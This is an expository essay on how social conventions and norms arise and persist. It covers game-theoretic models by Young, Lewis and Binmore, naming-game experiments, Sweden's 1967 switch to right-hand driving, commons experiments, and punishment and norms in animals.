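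Once a convention of this kind exists, it needs little legal enforcement. Sugden (1989), in *Spontaneous Order*, points out that British drivers often break the laws on seat belts and windscreen wipers, but almost always keep left, as do even most drunk drivers.

### Rare mistakes

Under the replicator equation, a convention that everyone follows lasts for ever. Real conventions sometimes collapse, and the economist H. Peyton Young has developed a model that allows for this. In one version of it, which Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, describes, people play a coordination game again and again:

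1. Each player looks at a random sample of what others did in the recent past. Older events drop out of memory.
2. The player usually chooses whatever would pay best if others go on behaving as they did in the sample.
3. Occasionally the player does something else, through inattention, curiosity or an odd belief.

Young calls the general approach stochastic evolutionary game theory, and learning from samples is often called adaptive play. The players want to do well, but they don't try to steer the group or predict where it is heading. Without the mistakes in the third step, a group that had reached a convention would stay there. Sometimes a cluster of mistakes appears in enough people's samples to change their best choice, and the whole group switches to another convention. Over a very long period, the group spends most of its time in the conventions that are hardest to leave, which Young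 calls stochastically stable.

In the version of the driving game in which the right is better, meeting on the right is worth 2 to each driver and meeting on the left is worth 1. If each driver samples ten past encounters and everyone keeps left, a driver will switch once four drivers in her sample have kept right by mistake, because 4 × 2 is more than 6 × 1. If everyone keeps right, she will switch only after seeing seven mistakes, because 7 × 1 is more than 3 × 2 but 6 × 1 is less than 4 × 2. If drivers make the wrong choice once in every hundred encounters, the chance of four mistakes in a row is one in 100 million and the chance of seven is one in 100 trillion, so the group is far more likely to leave the worse convention than the better one.

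Rare mistakes don't always favour the convention that is best for everyone. Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, discusses materials that can be used as both money and jewellery. A material is useful as money only if the other person accepts it too, but anyone can enjoy it as jewellery. Suppose gold is worth 6 as money and 1 as jewellery, and shells are worth 3 for each purpose. Everyone would get 7 if they all used gold, but only 6 if they all used shells. However, someone who uses gold in a society that uses shells gets only 1, while someone who uses shells in a society that uses gold still gets 3. People will abandon gold once more than four-ninths of those in their samples use shells, but will abandon shells only once more than five-ninths use gold, so in the long run the society mostly uses shells.

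The process also tends to favour compromise. In another of Young's examples, two parties can agree on a contract that gives them 5 and 1, 3 and 3, or 1 and 5, but both get nothing if they ask for different contracts. People who receive only 1 have little to lose, so they will hold out for 5 once more than a sixth of the other side seems willing to accept 1. Under the equal contract, neither side will ask for 5 until more than three-eighths of the other side seems willing to accept 1. The equal contract is therefore the most stable. In *Conventional Contracts*, Young (1998) finds that the process more generally tends to favour contracts that waste nothing and give neither side an extreme share.

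An experiment by Edoardo Gallo, which Young reviews, tested the theory's more specific prediction that people who see only a few past demands will do worse in bargaining, because they are easily frightened into asking for less. Six buyers repeatedly bargained with a computer over 17 units. Each side made a demand, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 17. Buyers learned about some of the computer's earlier demands from the buyers they were connected to. In a network where every buyer had four connections, the buyers settled on a common demand in 11 of 13 trials, after 33 rounds on average. In another network, five of the buyers were connected only to the sixth. As predicted, buyers in the better-connected network demanded more, by about 10%.

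The experiment supports the part of the model about learning from samples, but it offers less support for the claims about the long run. In the driving example above, a group might need 100 million encounters to escape from the worse side of the road. Young acknowledges that the speed of escape depends on how often people actually make mistakes, which the experiment did not set out to measure.

### Customary shares of a harvest

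Young's main evidence from outside the laboratory concerns sharecropping, which he used to illustrate the theory as early as *The Economics of Convention* (1996). The Indian surveys described earlier found nearly uniform terms within each village. Economic theory predicts instead that shares will vary from farm to farm, because the land, the tenant's skill and both parties' attitudes to risk vary.

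*The Terms of Agricultural Contracts* (2000) reports that almost everywhere, in rich and poor countries, landlords and tenants divide the crop by simple fractions, such as one-half or two-thirds. The fractions change little with the quality of the land, local wages or the risk of a bad harvest. The paper cites work by the economists Pranab Bardhan and Ashok Rudra, among others.

The most detailed figures come from Illinois, where Young reports that more than half of farm contracts in the late twentieth century specified fixed shares, and over 90% of these gave the landlord a half, two-fifths or a third of the crop. In *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, Young and Burke (2000) modelled landlords and tenants who care about both their expected returns and conforming to local practice. The model predicts patches of nearly uniform contracts, with sudden jumps in terms at the boundaries.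 The Illinois data largely fit this prediction. Regional customs roughly matched average conditions in each region, but farms within a region varied a good deal in ways their contracts did not reflect.

Landlords and tenants deliberately agree to these contracts, but nobody chose the custom that makes one-half the normal share in one district and three-fifths in the next. Where soil changes gradually, a sudden jump in the terms is hard to explain without custom. This pattern could also have formed if each district had simply copied its earliest contracts, so it is better evidence that precedent matters than that rare mistakes select the most stable terms.

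### Millikan on precedent

Ruth Millikan, whose theory of proper functions explains natural norms, defines a natural convention by two features. It is a pattern that people reproduce from earlier examples, and it spreads partly through the weight of precedent, not because it works better than any alternative.

Wearing black to a funeral is a convention in this sense. People do it because others did it before them, and they would wear white if that were the precedent. Someone who copies a neighbour's way of sharpening knives is also reproducing a pattern, but does so because the method gives a better edge, not because of precedent.

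Millikan intends this account to be much simpler than Lewis's. It does not require that most people follow the pattern, that a rule tell them to, or that they reason about what others expect. It also covers conventions that don't coordinate anything, such as wearing black to a funeral, which can go ahead even if the mourners' clothes don't match.

A convention can still have a proper function. People shake hands partly because earlier handshakes succeeded as greetings, so greeting is the handshake's proper function. That success explains why people copy some form of greeting, and precedent explains why they copy the handshake rather than the bow.

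Millikan requires only that precedent be part of the explanation for a behavior, so nearly every copied habit may be conventional to some degree. This seems right for sharecropping, but it makes the definition less useful for sharply distinguishing conventions from other behavior.

Precedent can also sustain a convention that was first chosen deliberately. Legislators originally set up American social security to encourage people to retire at 65. In the early 1960s, a change in the law made the expected benefits about the same for anyone who retired between 62 and 65. Yet Young reports that an unusually large number of people kept retiring at exactly 65 until well into the 1990s. By then, they were doing so largely because 65 had become the normal age to retire.

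### Naming games

In an experiment published in 2015, Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli watched groups of people create conventions from scratch, whereas researchers who study contracts and retirement ages have to work out afterwards how a custom began. As Young describes it, each trial involved between 24 and 96 people and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, the experimenters paired each person anonymously with someone else, showed everyone the same picture of a face, and gave them 20 seconds to type any name for it. Partners who typed the same name earned a reward, and otherwise they paid a small penalty. Each person learned only what their own partners had typed, and nobody knew how the network connected the players.

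The outcome depended on who could meet whom. When players were placed in a notional ring and could meet only their four nearest neighbours, by the tenth round of a typical trial they had settled on several names, each in its own stretch of the ring, with disagreement at the borders. When anyone could meet anyone, players failed to match more often at first, but one name was dominant by round 10 and had replaced all the others by round 24.

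The ring resembles the patches of farm contracts in Illinois, and the fully mixed group resembles the population in the replicator equation, where a small lead keeps growing. The players chose every name deliberately, but no one compared the names on the group's behalf. The experimenters supplied the problem and the reward, so the experiment shows how a group can settle on a convention when its members already need one. Other researchers have since had language models play similar games.

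In 2018, Centola and colleagues tested whether a minority could overturn an established name. They added people who kept using a new name, whatever their partners said. A large enough minority, though well short of half, won over the rest of the group.

A simple calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose a quarter of a large group always uses the new name, and the others use whichever name they heard more often in their last five encounters. At first, only the committed quarter uses the new name. But by chance, about one in ten of the others hear it at least three times out of five and switch. This raises the new name's share to 33%, so more people switch, and the share climbs to 40%, 49% and 61%, until nearly everyone uses it. A small difference in the size of the minority can decide whether a convention survives. If only 15% are committed, the new name stalls at about 20%.

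Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a similar process, in which young people adopt a behaviour once enough of their neighbours have, may explain rapid changes in norms about smoking indoors and when it is acceptable to text. They also review simulations in which very simple agents develop a shared vocabulary if they have feedback about what a speaker meant, a bias against ambiguous words and some way of forgetting. The agents can do this without thinking about one another's minds, but Hawkins and colleagues doubt that they could cope with the flexibility of real conversation.

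### Adjustment and reasoning

Binmore distinguishes two ways of reaching an equilibrium. In what he calls evolutive game theory, trial and error changes what the players do until no available change would make them more successful. The players may be fish, insects, or Hume's rowers, who adjust their strokes until the boat runs smoothly. In eductive game theory, perfectly rational players work out what to do from what they know about the game and one another.

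Binmore thinks adjustment explains most conventions, partly because people often cannot settle on one equilibrium by reasoning alone. Suppose Alice and Bob get 5 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 4. Both cooperating and both refusing are equilibria, and both players prefer the first. Bob learns nothing about Alice's plans if she promises to cooperate, because she benefits from his cooperation whatever she intends. She gets 5 instead of 0 if she keeps her promise, and 4 instead of 2 if she breaks it. People may have other reasons to trust each other, but those reasons do not follow from rationality alone.

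He also rejects Lewis's requirement that a convention be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. In the standard theory of knowledge, something can become common knowledge only through a public event, one that cannot happen without everyone knowing it has happened. Eye contact between two people may be such an event, but the population of France has never had one that made driving on the right common knowledge. Driving on the right in France would therefore not be a convention under Lewis's definition.

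The main argument for Lewis's requirement comes from a puzzle about two generals who will win if they attack together but fail badly if either attacks alone. The first general sends a messenger to propose an attack, and the second sends one back to agree. Enemy soldiers might catch any messenger, so the second general cannot be sure that his reply arrived. If the first general sends a confirmation, he cannot be sure that it arrived either, and no number of messengers can make the plan common knowledge. The economist Ariel Rubinstein turned this into a game between two people whose computers automatically confirm every email. He proved that if the players take a default action when no message is sent, they must also take it however many messages get through.

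Binmore and Larry Samuelson changed one assumption by letting the players decide whether to send a confirmation. The game then has many equilibria in which the players coordinate after some fixed number of messages. In the simplest, one friend suggests meeting for coffee, the other replies "OK", and both turn up, although the second never learns whether the reply arrived. Other equilibria need more messages. Binmore compares these to the end of a dinner party, when guests edge towards the door while they and their host keep assuring each other that it is fine to leave.

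A defender of Lewis could weaken the requirement, so that people need common knowledge only that most others conform, or need only believe things with high probability. Binmore replies that each version still needs an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, which raises essentially the same difficulty. He seems right about large societies. A driver in France needs to expect oncoming cars to keep right, and she can learn this from experience without forming a view about what their drivers think she believes.

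Binmore and his colleagues also watched conventions form in an experiment at the University of Michigan. Pairs of people each demanded a share of some money, and received what they had demanded if the two demands were compatible. For the first ten rounds they played against robots, which steered each group towards one of four possible divisions. They then played thirty rounds against other people in their group. The groups began by repeating what they had learned from the robots, but every group moved to an exact equilibrium, and different groups reached different ones. Afterwards, people tended to say the division their own group had reached was the fair one.

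## Conventions chosen by deliberation

In the naming games, nobody chose a name for the whole group. A group selects a convention deliberately only if someone represents at least two alternatives, compares them, adopts one for the group and makes the choice known. If a committee decided that everyone should drive on the right but told no one, the decision would not change how people drive.

Groups can meet these conditions in at least four ways:

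- **Agreement.** Everyone concerned accepts the same option. For example, four campers who keep searching the same ground for firewood may agree that each will take a different direction.
- **Vote.** People state their preferences, and a counting rule turns these into one result, which also applies to those who voted against it. The group must already have a counting rule.
- **Stipulation.** Someone declares what a word, symbol or unit will mean, and other people can adopt it or ignore it.
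- **Legislation.** A body with authority makes a rule for people who mostly took no part in the decision, and often attaches penalties.

One person can stipulate a convention without a group. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that the axioms of geometry were conventions of this kind. He held that experiments could guide the choice of axioms, but that only the need to avoid contradiction limited it. Cailin O'Connor describes more everyday cases in *Convention for One*. In one, Kate often wakes at night and takes a pill, but cannot remember in the morning whether she took it. She starts tipping the bottle over as a signal to herself. The signal is arbitrary, since an upright bottle could have meant the same thing, and it works because she can see the bottle later.

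### Lewis's definition

Lewis (1969), in *Convention*, set out to define convention in a way that would cover language, which its speakers never agreed to adopt. He started from coordination problems that keep recurring. In his main definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in full, a regularity is a convention in a population if the following hold whenever the problem arises:

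1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, as long as at least all but one do.
5. There is an alternative, incompatible with the first regularity, that everyone would want everyone to follow if at least all but one followed it.

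It must also be common knowledge in the population that all five clauses hold. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

Driving in France fits the clauses well. Drivers keep right and expect others to do so. They all care much more about avoiding a collision than about which side they use. If every driver but one keeps right, they all want the last one to keep right too, and the same would be true if the convention were to keep left.

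Clause 4 excludes some regularities that other theorists call conventions, such as the ownership rule in the Hawk-Dove game. With the payoffs used earlier, an animal that follows the rule earns 1 on average against another that follows it. Against a Dove it would average 1.5, because it would take the whole resource as owner and half as intruder. Each animal would therefore do better if its opponents played Dove instead of following the rule. The economist Robert Sugden thinks such rules are conventions anyway, and his account omits the clause.

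Lewis accepted a similar result for fashion. Suppose many guests at a party want to dress like the majority, but also want a few badly dressed people to sneer at. They may all end up in the same clothes, and none would wish they had dressed differently. But some would be pleased if their enemies had, so Lewis did not count their way of dressing as a convention.

Critics have found other clauses too strict. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued that a social circle can have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner even if few people still send them, which conflicts with clause 1. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members know of no alternative, so clause 5 cannot be common knowledge among them, but their language still seems conventional. Burge's case suggests that only deliberately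 selected conventions require someone to have thought of an alternative.

### Common knowledge

Lewis required that conventions be common knowledge, and he described how a public fact can give people reasons for expectations about one another's expectations. He did not believe that people must therefore think an endless series of thoughts about one another, and remarked that they rarely have expectations beyond about the fourth order (my expectation about your expectation about mine, and so on).

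Suppose you tell me to my face that you will come back tomorrow. Your statement has three features:

1. We both have reason to believe that you made it.
2. It indicates to both of us that we both have reason to believe this.
3. It indicates to both of us that you will return.

If we also have reason to think that we draw conclusions in the same way, I have reason to believe that you expect me to expect you to do your part, and each further step follows similarly. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, regard this analysis of how common knowledge arises as a strength that later theories lack. In this analysis, people have reasons to hold these beliefs whether or not they ever think them through.

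This weakens Binmore's objection about French drivers. Lewis thought that ordinary experience could provide the reasons, since someone who has seen only right-hand driving across the United States can infer that other drivers have seen the same. But Binmore is still right that people can follow a convention without using any of these reasons.

### Agreement, salience and precedent

For Lewis, a convention rests on expectations that fit together, and agreement is only one source of them. When two people arrange to meet, each sees evidence of where the other intends to go, and each sees that the other has noticed it too. They can state their intentions without promising anything, because once each expects the other to be at a certain place, each does best by going there. If someone promises so solemnly that she would go even if she expected nobody to be there, she no longer has a coordination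 problem.

Agreement works particularly well when the payoffs resemble those of the driving game. A driver who announces that she will keep right has no motive to lie, because if she did, she would collide with anyone who believed her. Binmore's example of Alice's promise is different because Alice benefits from Bob's cooperation even if she intends to break her word.

Lewis's other two sources are salience and precedent. An option is salient if it stands out from the rest in a way everyone notices. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York if they could not communicate, and most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Lewis treated precedent as a kind of salience, since the solution that worked last time stands out. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone company used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents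 soon developed a convention that the original caller would call back, which lasted about a decade until the cut-offs ended.

### Gilbert's objection

Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, argued that perfectly rational people cannot solve a coordination problem from salience alone. In her example, a kidnapper puts Sally and Joe in separate cells. Each has four coloured buttons, and they will go free only if they press the same colour. Over a loudspeaker they both hear a radio report about a party where the food, clothes and tablecloths are all red, so red stands out for both of them. It seems obvious that they should press red, but Gilbert asks how Sally could work this out:

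1. Sally should press red if Joe will.
2. Joe is rational, so he will press red if he has reason to expect that she will.
3. To find out whether he has such a reason, Sally must consider how he would predict her choice.
4. He would reason about her exactly as she is reasoning about him, so she is back where she started.

The philosopher Jane Heal argued that choosing the salient option is rational because it is the only way to coordinate, or at least the easiest and most reliable. Gilbert replies that pressing blue would work just as well if both did it. She adds that an option can stand out because people want to avoid it. If the radio had announced that Sally and Joe both had a phobia of red and would avoid it no matter what, red would be the most conspicuous button, but neither would press it.

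Gilbert accepts that salience helps people. She suggests that we feel a pull towards whatever stands out, perhaps because we evolved to, and that we then have no reason to resist it. She recognises that Lewis did not treat salience as a reason for action, and aims her argument mainly at writers who did.

Sugden, in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, defends Lewis on similar grounds. Lewis relied on the fact that people tend to repeat what has worked and to see the same similarities between one case and the next. Schelling found that when two people try to write down the same side of a coin, large majorities write "heads". If 80% of people do, a player who writes "heads" will match a random partner 80% of the time, and one who writes "tails" only 20% of the time. Schelling concluded that a theory of rational play should not require people to ignore clues that help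 them win.

This reply is convincing for human beings, who know roughly what other people notice. It leaves Gilbert's argument intact for agents who know only that the others are rational. Agents with different habits of attention might fail to coordinate even if each reasoned perfectly. In *Rationality, coordination, and convention* (1990), Gilbert extended the argument to precedent and suggested that rational agents may need commitments like those that agreements create. Paul Weirich disagrees in *Coordination and Hyperrationality*. He grants that agents who are rational only in the game theorist's sense may fail to coordinate, but argues that fully rational agents can succeed without jointly accepting any principle.

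Schönherr (2021), in *Salience reasoning in coordination games*, finds a different problem in Lewis's account. If you and I have always had lunch at McDonald's, each of us can predict that the other will go there today. But once I form a view about where you expect me to go, that view determines my prediction of what you will do, and our past lunches no longer count as separate evidence. Schönherr compares this to learning that a red light is shining on a chair, after which its red appearance is no longer a reason to think it is red. He concludes that I should rely on precedent first, while suspending judgment about what you expect. Many people probably do this already when they go to the usual place without deliberating.

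### Why some conventions did not begin in agreement

If agreement is such a good way to coordinate, we might suppose that people agreed on every convention at some point in the past. Russell's remark about people who could not yet speak counts against this, as does a question that W. V. Quine asked later: "What is convention when there can be no thought of convening?" Their argument has three premises:

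1. To agree on a convention, people must be able to propose it and accept it.
2. Proposing and accepting require a language.
3. Every language depends on conventions.

If all three are true, every agreement relies on conventions that already exist. People may have settled some of those conventions by an earlier agreement, but that agreement relied on conventions too. Since language has not existed forever, its first conventions must have arisen without agreement.

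The second premise is the easiest to doubt. If two people understand pointing and nodding without any convention, they can reach a simple agreement, such as which path to take, before they have a language. But it is hard to imagine people agreeing on the rules of a grammar this way.

The argument rules out agreement only as the origin of the first language. Any other convention, and even most of them, could have begun by agreement. People who can already speak can adopt the metre, invent new words or construct a whole language such as Esperanto. The argument also doesn't explain how the first words acquired their meanings. Russell thought they did so through a natural process that nobody yet understood.

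Quine and the philosopher Morton White went further and doubted that language is conventional at all. As Lewis presents it, their reasoning needs the extra premise that conventions are agreements. Lewis rejected this premise and wrote his book largely to explain what a convention could be without an agreement.

Hume had used a similar argument against Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people created government by a contract. According to Hume, a promise binds people only because there is already a convention about what saying "I promise" commits them to, so a contract cannot be the source of all social order. Quine found another such regress in logic. There are infinitely many logical truths, but people can stipulate only finitely many statements. To derive the rest, they would already have to use logic.

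### Sweden changes sides

Governments have often changed which side of the road people drive on, and Sweden's change in 1967 is one of the best documented. According to Popular Science, Sweden first ordered traffic to keep left in 1734. By the mid-twentieth century, traffic in all the surrounding countries kept right. Most Swedish cars also had the steering wheel on the left, so drivers sat next to the kerb and had a poor view of oncoming traffic when overtaking. The two sides of the road were therefore no longer equally good, but no driver could safely switch alone.

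In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament nevertheless voted in May 1963, by almost six to one, to switch to the right. According to Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, it did so partly because the Council of Europe and a Scandinavian council had urged the change, and partly because officials expected cross-border traffic to grow from 1.5 million vehicles in 1955 to at least 15 million in 1970.

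Delay had made the change much more expensive. Officials put the cost at 16 million kronor in 1943, 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959. By 1967 the estimate was over 600 million (about $120 million), a larger increase than inflation could come close to explaining. Over half of the money went to converting buses, trams and other vehicles, and about 40% went to changing roads and traffic controls. The government raised most of it through a special tax on vehicles.

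A national commission spent the next four years preparing:

- **Training.** Experiments with simulated driving found that people who practised on the right and then went back to the left made more mistakes than people who had not practised. The commission therefore decided against training drivers on the right before the change.
- **Roads.** Workers altered about 800 traffic signals and put up or replaced some 220,000 signs, many of which they kept covered until the day. They painted the new road markings in white, and drivers were to follow the old yellow ones until the change.
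- **Publicity.** Every household received a 32-page pamphlet. The campaign's logo appeared on cups, socks and underwear, and a song called "Keep to the right, Svensson" reached number five in the charts.

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right early on Sunday 3 September 1967. The authorities stopped ordinary traffic for five hours in most of the country and for up to 28 hours in Stockholm. At 4:50 a.m., the drivers still on the road stopped, crossed to the right and waited until 5:00 to drive on.

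The change went smoothly. Sweden had 157 reported accidents that day, far fewer than usual. Baldwin reports that over the first two months, fatal accidents were well below the seasonal average, although the total number of accidents was about normal. The average driver drifted back to the left at least once, and many pedestrians still looked the wrong way before crossing. In a poll nearly two months after the change, 57% favoured it and 20% opposed it.

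The safety benefit of the new side is harder to measure. Road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1965 to 1,077 in 1967, but the change affected only the last four months of that year. The government had also lowered speed limits, and people probably drove more carefully for a while. Deaths rose again later, though they continued to fall relative to the number of cars. The economist Felix Rösel, whose work Popular Science describes, tried to separate these effects and estimated that having the steering wheel on the wrong side increased the risk by about a third. He also estimated that an earlier change could have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966.

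The Swedish case meets all four conditions for deliberate selection, although most voters had rejected the option that parliament chose. Drivers probably moved to the right mainly because they expected the others to move at the same minute, not because they feared punishment. Lewis pointed out that if he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would too, whatever the highway patrol did. In Sweden, the law and the publicity created the shared expectation, and a driver who had voted to keep left had as much reason to act on it as anyone else.

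### How fast chosen conventions spread

Conventions rarely change in one morning, and language allows a broader comparison between those that institutions change and those that change without direction. In *The dynamics of norm change in the cultural evolution of language*, Amato and colleagues (2018) used a large collection of books published between 1800 and 2008 to study 2,541 changes of spelling and vocabulary in English and Spanish. For each change, they tracked how often the new form appeared relative to the old one.

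One study of spelling changes in books found three patterns. When a formal institution such as the Royal Spanish Academy ordered a new spelling, the switch in books was abrupt. When an informal authority such as a dictionary recommended the new form, the change was smoother. Changes that no authority directed were more gradual. A simple model in which writers follow either an authority or one another's usage reproduced all three patterns.

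The first pattern differs from the other two much as Sweden's change differs from the slow drift of conventions in Young's models. But published books may make academies look more powerful than they are, because editors and printers correct what authors write. The academy also chose which spellings to reform, and it may have picked those that writers were ready to give up. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how quickly institutions can change print than of how quickly they can change what people write in letters.

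### Does it matter who chose the rule?

A group might follow a rule more faithfully if its members chose it than if someone else imposed it. Whether this is true matters most when people are tempted to break the rule, as in the shared food example.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied this kind of temptation in *Covenants With and Without a Sword*. In groups of eight, each person repeatedly divided 25 tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared resource that paid less per token as the group invested more. As in a fishery, each person had a reason to use the resource more than was good for the group. The researchers measured each group's gain from the resource as a share of the greatest possible gain, both before and after subtracting the costs of punishment.

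| What the group could do | Share of the possible gain | After the costs of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | – |
| Pay to fine one another, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the researchers | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, and choose to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |
| Talk once, and choose not to adopt fines | 56% | – |

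Talking helped even though nothing enforced what people said. Fines without discussion were nearly useless, because people spent so much punishing one another that they lost most of their gains. Groups that discussed the problem and adopted their own system of fines did best.

These results suggest that choosing a rule makes it work better, but they don't prove it, because the groups that adopted fines may have contained more cooperative people from the start. Those groups also designed their own fines, so their rule differed slightly from the one the researchers imposed on other groups.

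Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) avoided both problems in *Institutions and Behavior*. People in groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for several rounds, then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner. The fine was large enough to turn the dilemma into a coordination game. A computer then decided at random whether to count the votes. If it did not count them, it also decided at random whether the group would have the fine. The players then learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes or the computer had decided this.

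The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, which some groups had chosen and others had not. The fine increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it, and they estimated the difference at about 40%. Chance determined whether the votes counted, so a difference in character between the two sets of players cannot explain this.

There are at least two possible explanations. People may feel more bound by a decision they helped to make. A successful vote also shows that most of the group wanted the fine and therefore probably intends to cooperate, which in a coordination game is itself a good reason to cooperate. A computer's decision to impose the fine provides no such information about the other players. If the second explanation is right, a vote matters for the same reason the Swedish publicity campaign did: it changes what people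 expect of one another.

### Chosen rules that become habits, and customs that become law

People can keep following a rule after they forget choosing it. Lewis continues the story of the four campers, who at first keep to their directions because they promised to. Years later, they have forgotten the agreement, and Thomas, who never heard of it, has replaced Morgan. Each man still goes in his own direction because he knows he will have the ground to himself. Lewis thought the arrangement became a convention only as the force of the promises faded. It seems simpler to say that it was a convention throughout, since the alternatives were always there, and that only the reason for following it changed.

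Stipulations can also lose their special status. Physicists once defined kinetic energy as half the mass times the square of the velocity. Einstein's theory later led them to treat this formula as false, though it remains a good approximation at low speeds. Quine used the history of science to argue that a statement is conventional only while it is new, and that scientists later test and revise it like any other.

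Customs can also become law. People kept to one side of the road before any known law required it. Baldwin dates the first known legislation to 1736, in Saxony, and an English law to 1756. He thinks the customs may have come from the need to keep a sword hand free and, later, from where coachmen sat. A legislature that writes such a custom into law may compare alternatives, or it may only record what people already do. If it only records the custom, the convention remains unchosen even though the law was deliberate.

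The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that people overestimate how much of social order is designed. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), he distinguished made orders, such as an army or a firm, from grown orders, such as a market or a language, which result from what people do but not from anyone's plan. He argued mainly that no planner can collect the facts that matter in a large society, because they are scattered among millions of people who could not put much of what they know into words. Rules that have survived for a long time may reflect facts that nobody can state, so a reformer who sees no purpose in a rule may do damage by abolishing it.

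The argument is more persuasive for something as complicated as contract law than for the choice of which side of the road to drive on. The Swedish commission could count the buses and signs, test drivers in a simulator and predict most of what would go wrong. A rule's survival is also weak evidence that it is good, since a population can remain stuck with the worse of two conventions. Hayek accepted that an order that nobody planned can rest on rules that someone designed, and that law built up from judges' decisions can develop in a bad direction that only a legislature can reverse, just as no Swedish driver could have moved the traffic to the right alone.

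## Enforcement, and the evidence on animals and children

Swedish drivers needed little enforcement to keep right, but a village's limit on how much fish each boat may catch usually lasts only if people enforce it, with anything from a frown to a prison sentence. This is true whether the villagers voted for the limit or it developed gradually over generations. Villagers who choose a rule can also choose the penalties. If nobody chose the rule, the habit of punishing must have arisen without a plan too. This is puzzling, because punishing someone usually takes time or effort, or risks a fight.

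### What punishment can stabilise

Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain the puzzle in terms of free riding. Someone who punishes thieves protects the whole group, including people who never steal but leave the burden of punishing to others. If selection favours whoever does best, punishers should become less common as these free riders become more common.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, examined the problem in their 1992 paper *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. In their model, the members of a group first decide whether to do something costly, such as helping with a hunt, and then whether to punish one another. In one of the two ways punishment can survive, a member gains more from the others' help than it costs to force them all to help, so some members punish for their own benefit. Others can benefit without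 punishing, so punishers never become very common.

The other way depends on a strategy that Boyd and Richerson call moralistic. A moralist does the costly act, punishes anyone who doesn't, and also punishes anyone who fails to punish. Suppose everyone in a group of ten is a moralist. The act costs 4 points, and each punishment costs the target 1 point and the punisher half a point. A member who is thinking of changing strategy has two main options:

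- **Skip the act.** This saves 4 points, but the nine others punish and the member loses 9.
- **Do the act but never punish.** This saves half a point whenever someone else slips, but again the member loses 9.

Either option leaves a member worse off. In a group of *n* members, let *c* be the points a member loses by doing the act, *k* the points lost by punishing someone and *p* the points each punishment takes from its target. In this simplified version, the arrangement is stable if being punished by all the other members takes more points than doing the act or punishing someone, which means that (*n* − 1)*p* is greater than both *c* and *k*. If each punishment took only 0.4 points, a member who skipped the act would lose 3.6 points and save 4, and the arrangement would collapse.

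The condition does not require the act to benefit anyone. The same punishments could make ten people hunt together or wear painful shoes, which is why the title adds "or anything else". This helps explain how a group can keep a custom that harms all its members, and why neighbouring groups may enforce opposite rules.

The result concerns what can last and doesn't explain how moralists become common. A single moralist among nine people who skip the act would lose 4 points by doing it and 4.5 by punishing them all. Each of the nine would lose only 1 point, which is too little to make them do it. The strategy also seems to need further levels of punishment, since someone must punish those who don't punish the non-punishers. Robert Axelrod had already simulated punishment of non-punishers. Henrich and Boyd suggest that the series might end because each higher level has fewer offenders, so people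 lose less by punishing them. At some level the loss is so small that even a weak tendency to copy the majority can outweigh it.

### Do other animals have norms?

Many animals punish. Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and destroy the nest if the host throws their egg out. Female southern masked weavers tear up inadequate nests that males have built to court them. Researchers disagree about whether any animal punishment enforces a norm.

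Andrews and colleagues, who count any socially maintained pattern as a norm, compare norms along six dimensions:

| Dimension | Simplest form | Most demanding form |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-following | The pattern results from shared biology | People state and discuss rules in language |
| Understanding of behaviour | Learning what others tend to do | Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs |
| Collective agency | Each individual pursues its own goals | Members identify with the group |
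| Motivation | Immediate self-interest | Conforming for its own sake |
| Punishment | By the individual that was harmed | By institutions such as courts |
| Teaching | Tolerating some learners nearby | Schools |

Some human norms belong in the left-hand column. On a crowded escalator, for example, people who stand still get bumped from behind, so everyone walks, although each person only wants to reach the top. But not all animal behavior fits in the left-hand column. Cleaner fish cheat their clients less when other clients are watching, which suggests something like a concern for reputation.

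Two of their examples come close to social norms. Female vervet monkeys attack males that fail to join fights against neighbouring groups, and groom males that do join. Female cowbirds respond with sexual displays when a young male happens to sing part of the local song, which affects how quickly he learns it. Other songs would presumably have worked as well, so the local dialect looks like an unchosen convention that the females' reactions help maintain.

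Even so, Andrews and colleagues call the evidence for animal norms only suggestive. Researchers usually haven't recorded what happens to an animal that deviates from the group's behavior. In one case, a female chimpanzee that moved to a new community adopted the local females' habit of walking with crossed arms, and she became better integrated than another newcomer that didn't adopt it. But this is a comparison of only two animals, and the first may have copied the others because she already got on well with them.

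Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, take the stricter view that social norms must have two features. Norms have binding force, meaning that people ought to follow them and so have a reason to. They are also general, meaning that they apply equally to everyone who takes part in a practice. Primates follow some rules, such as "subordinates do not take food from dominants", but a monkey could learn this rule from being bitten, and fear of another bite would be enough to make it comply.

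Jensen and colleagues are right that fear can explain compliance. But their requirement that norms be general needs some care, because many human norms depend on rank. A rule that courtiers stand when the king enters is general only in that it applies to every courtier, and the primate rule applies to every subordinate in the same way.

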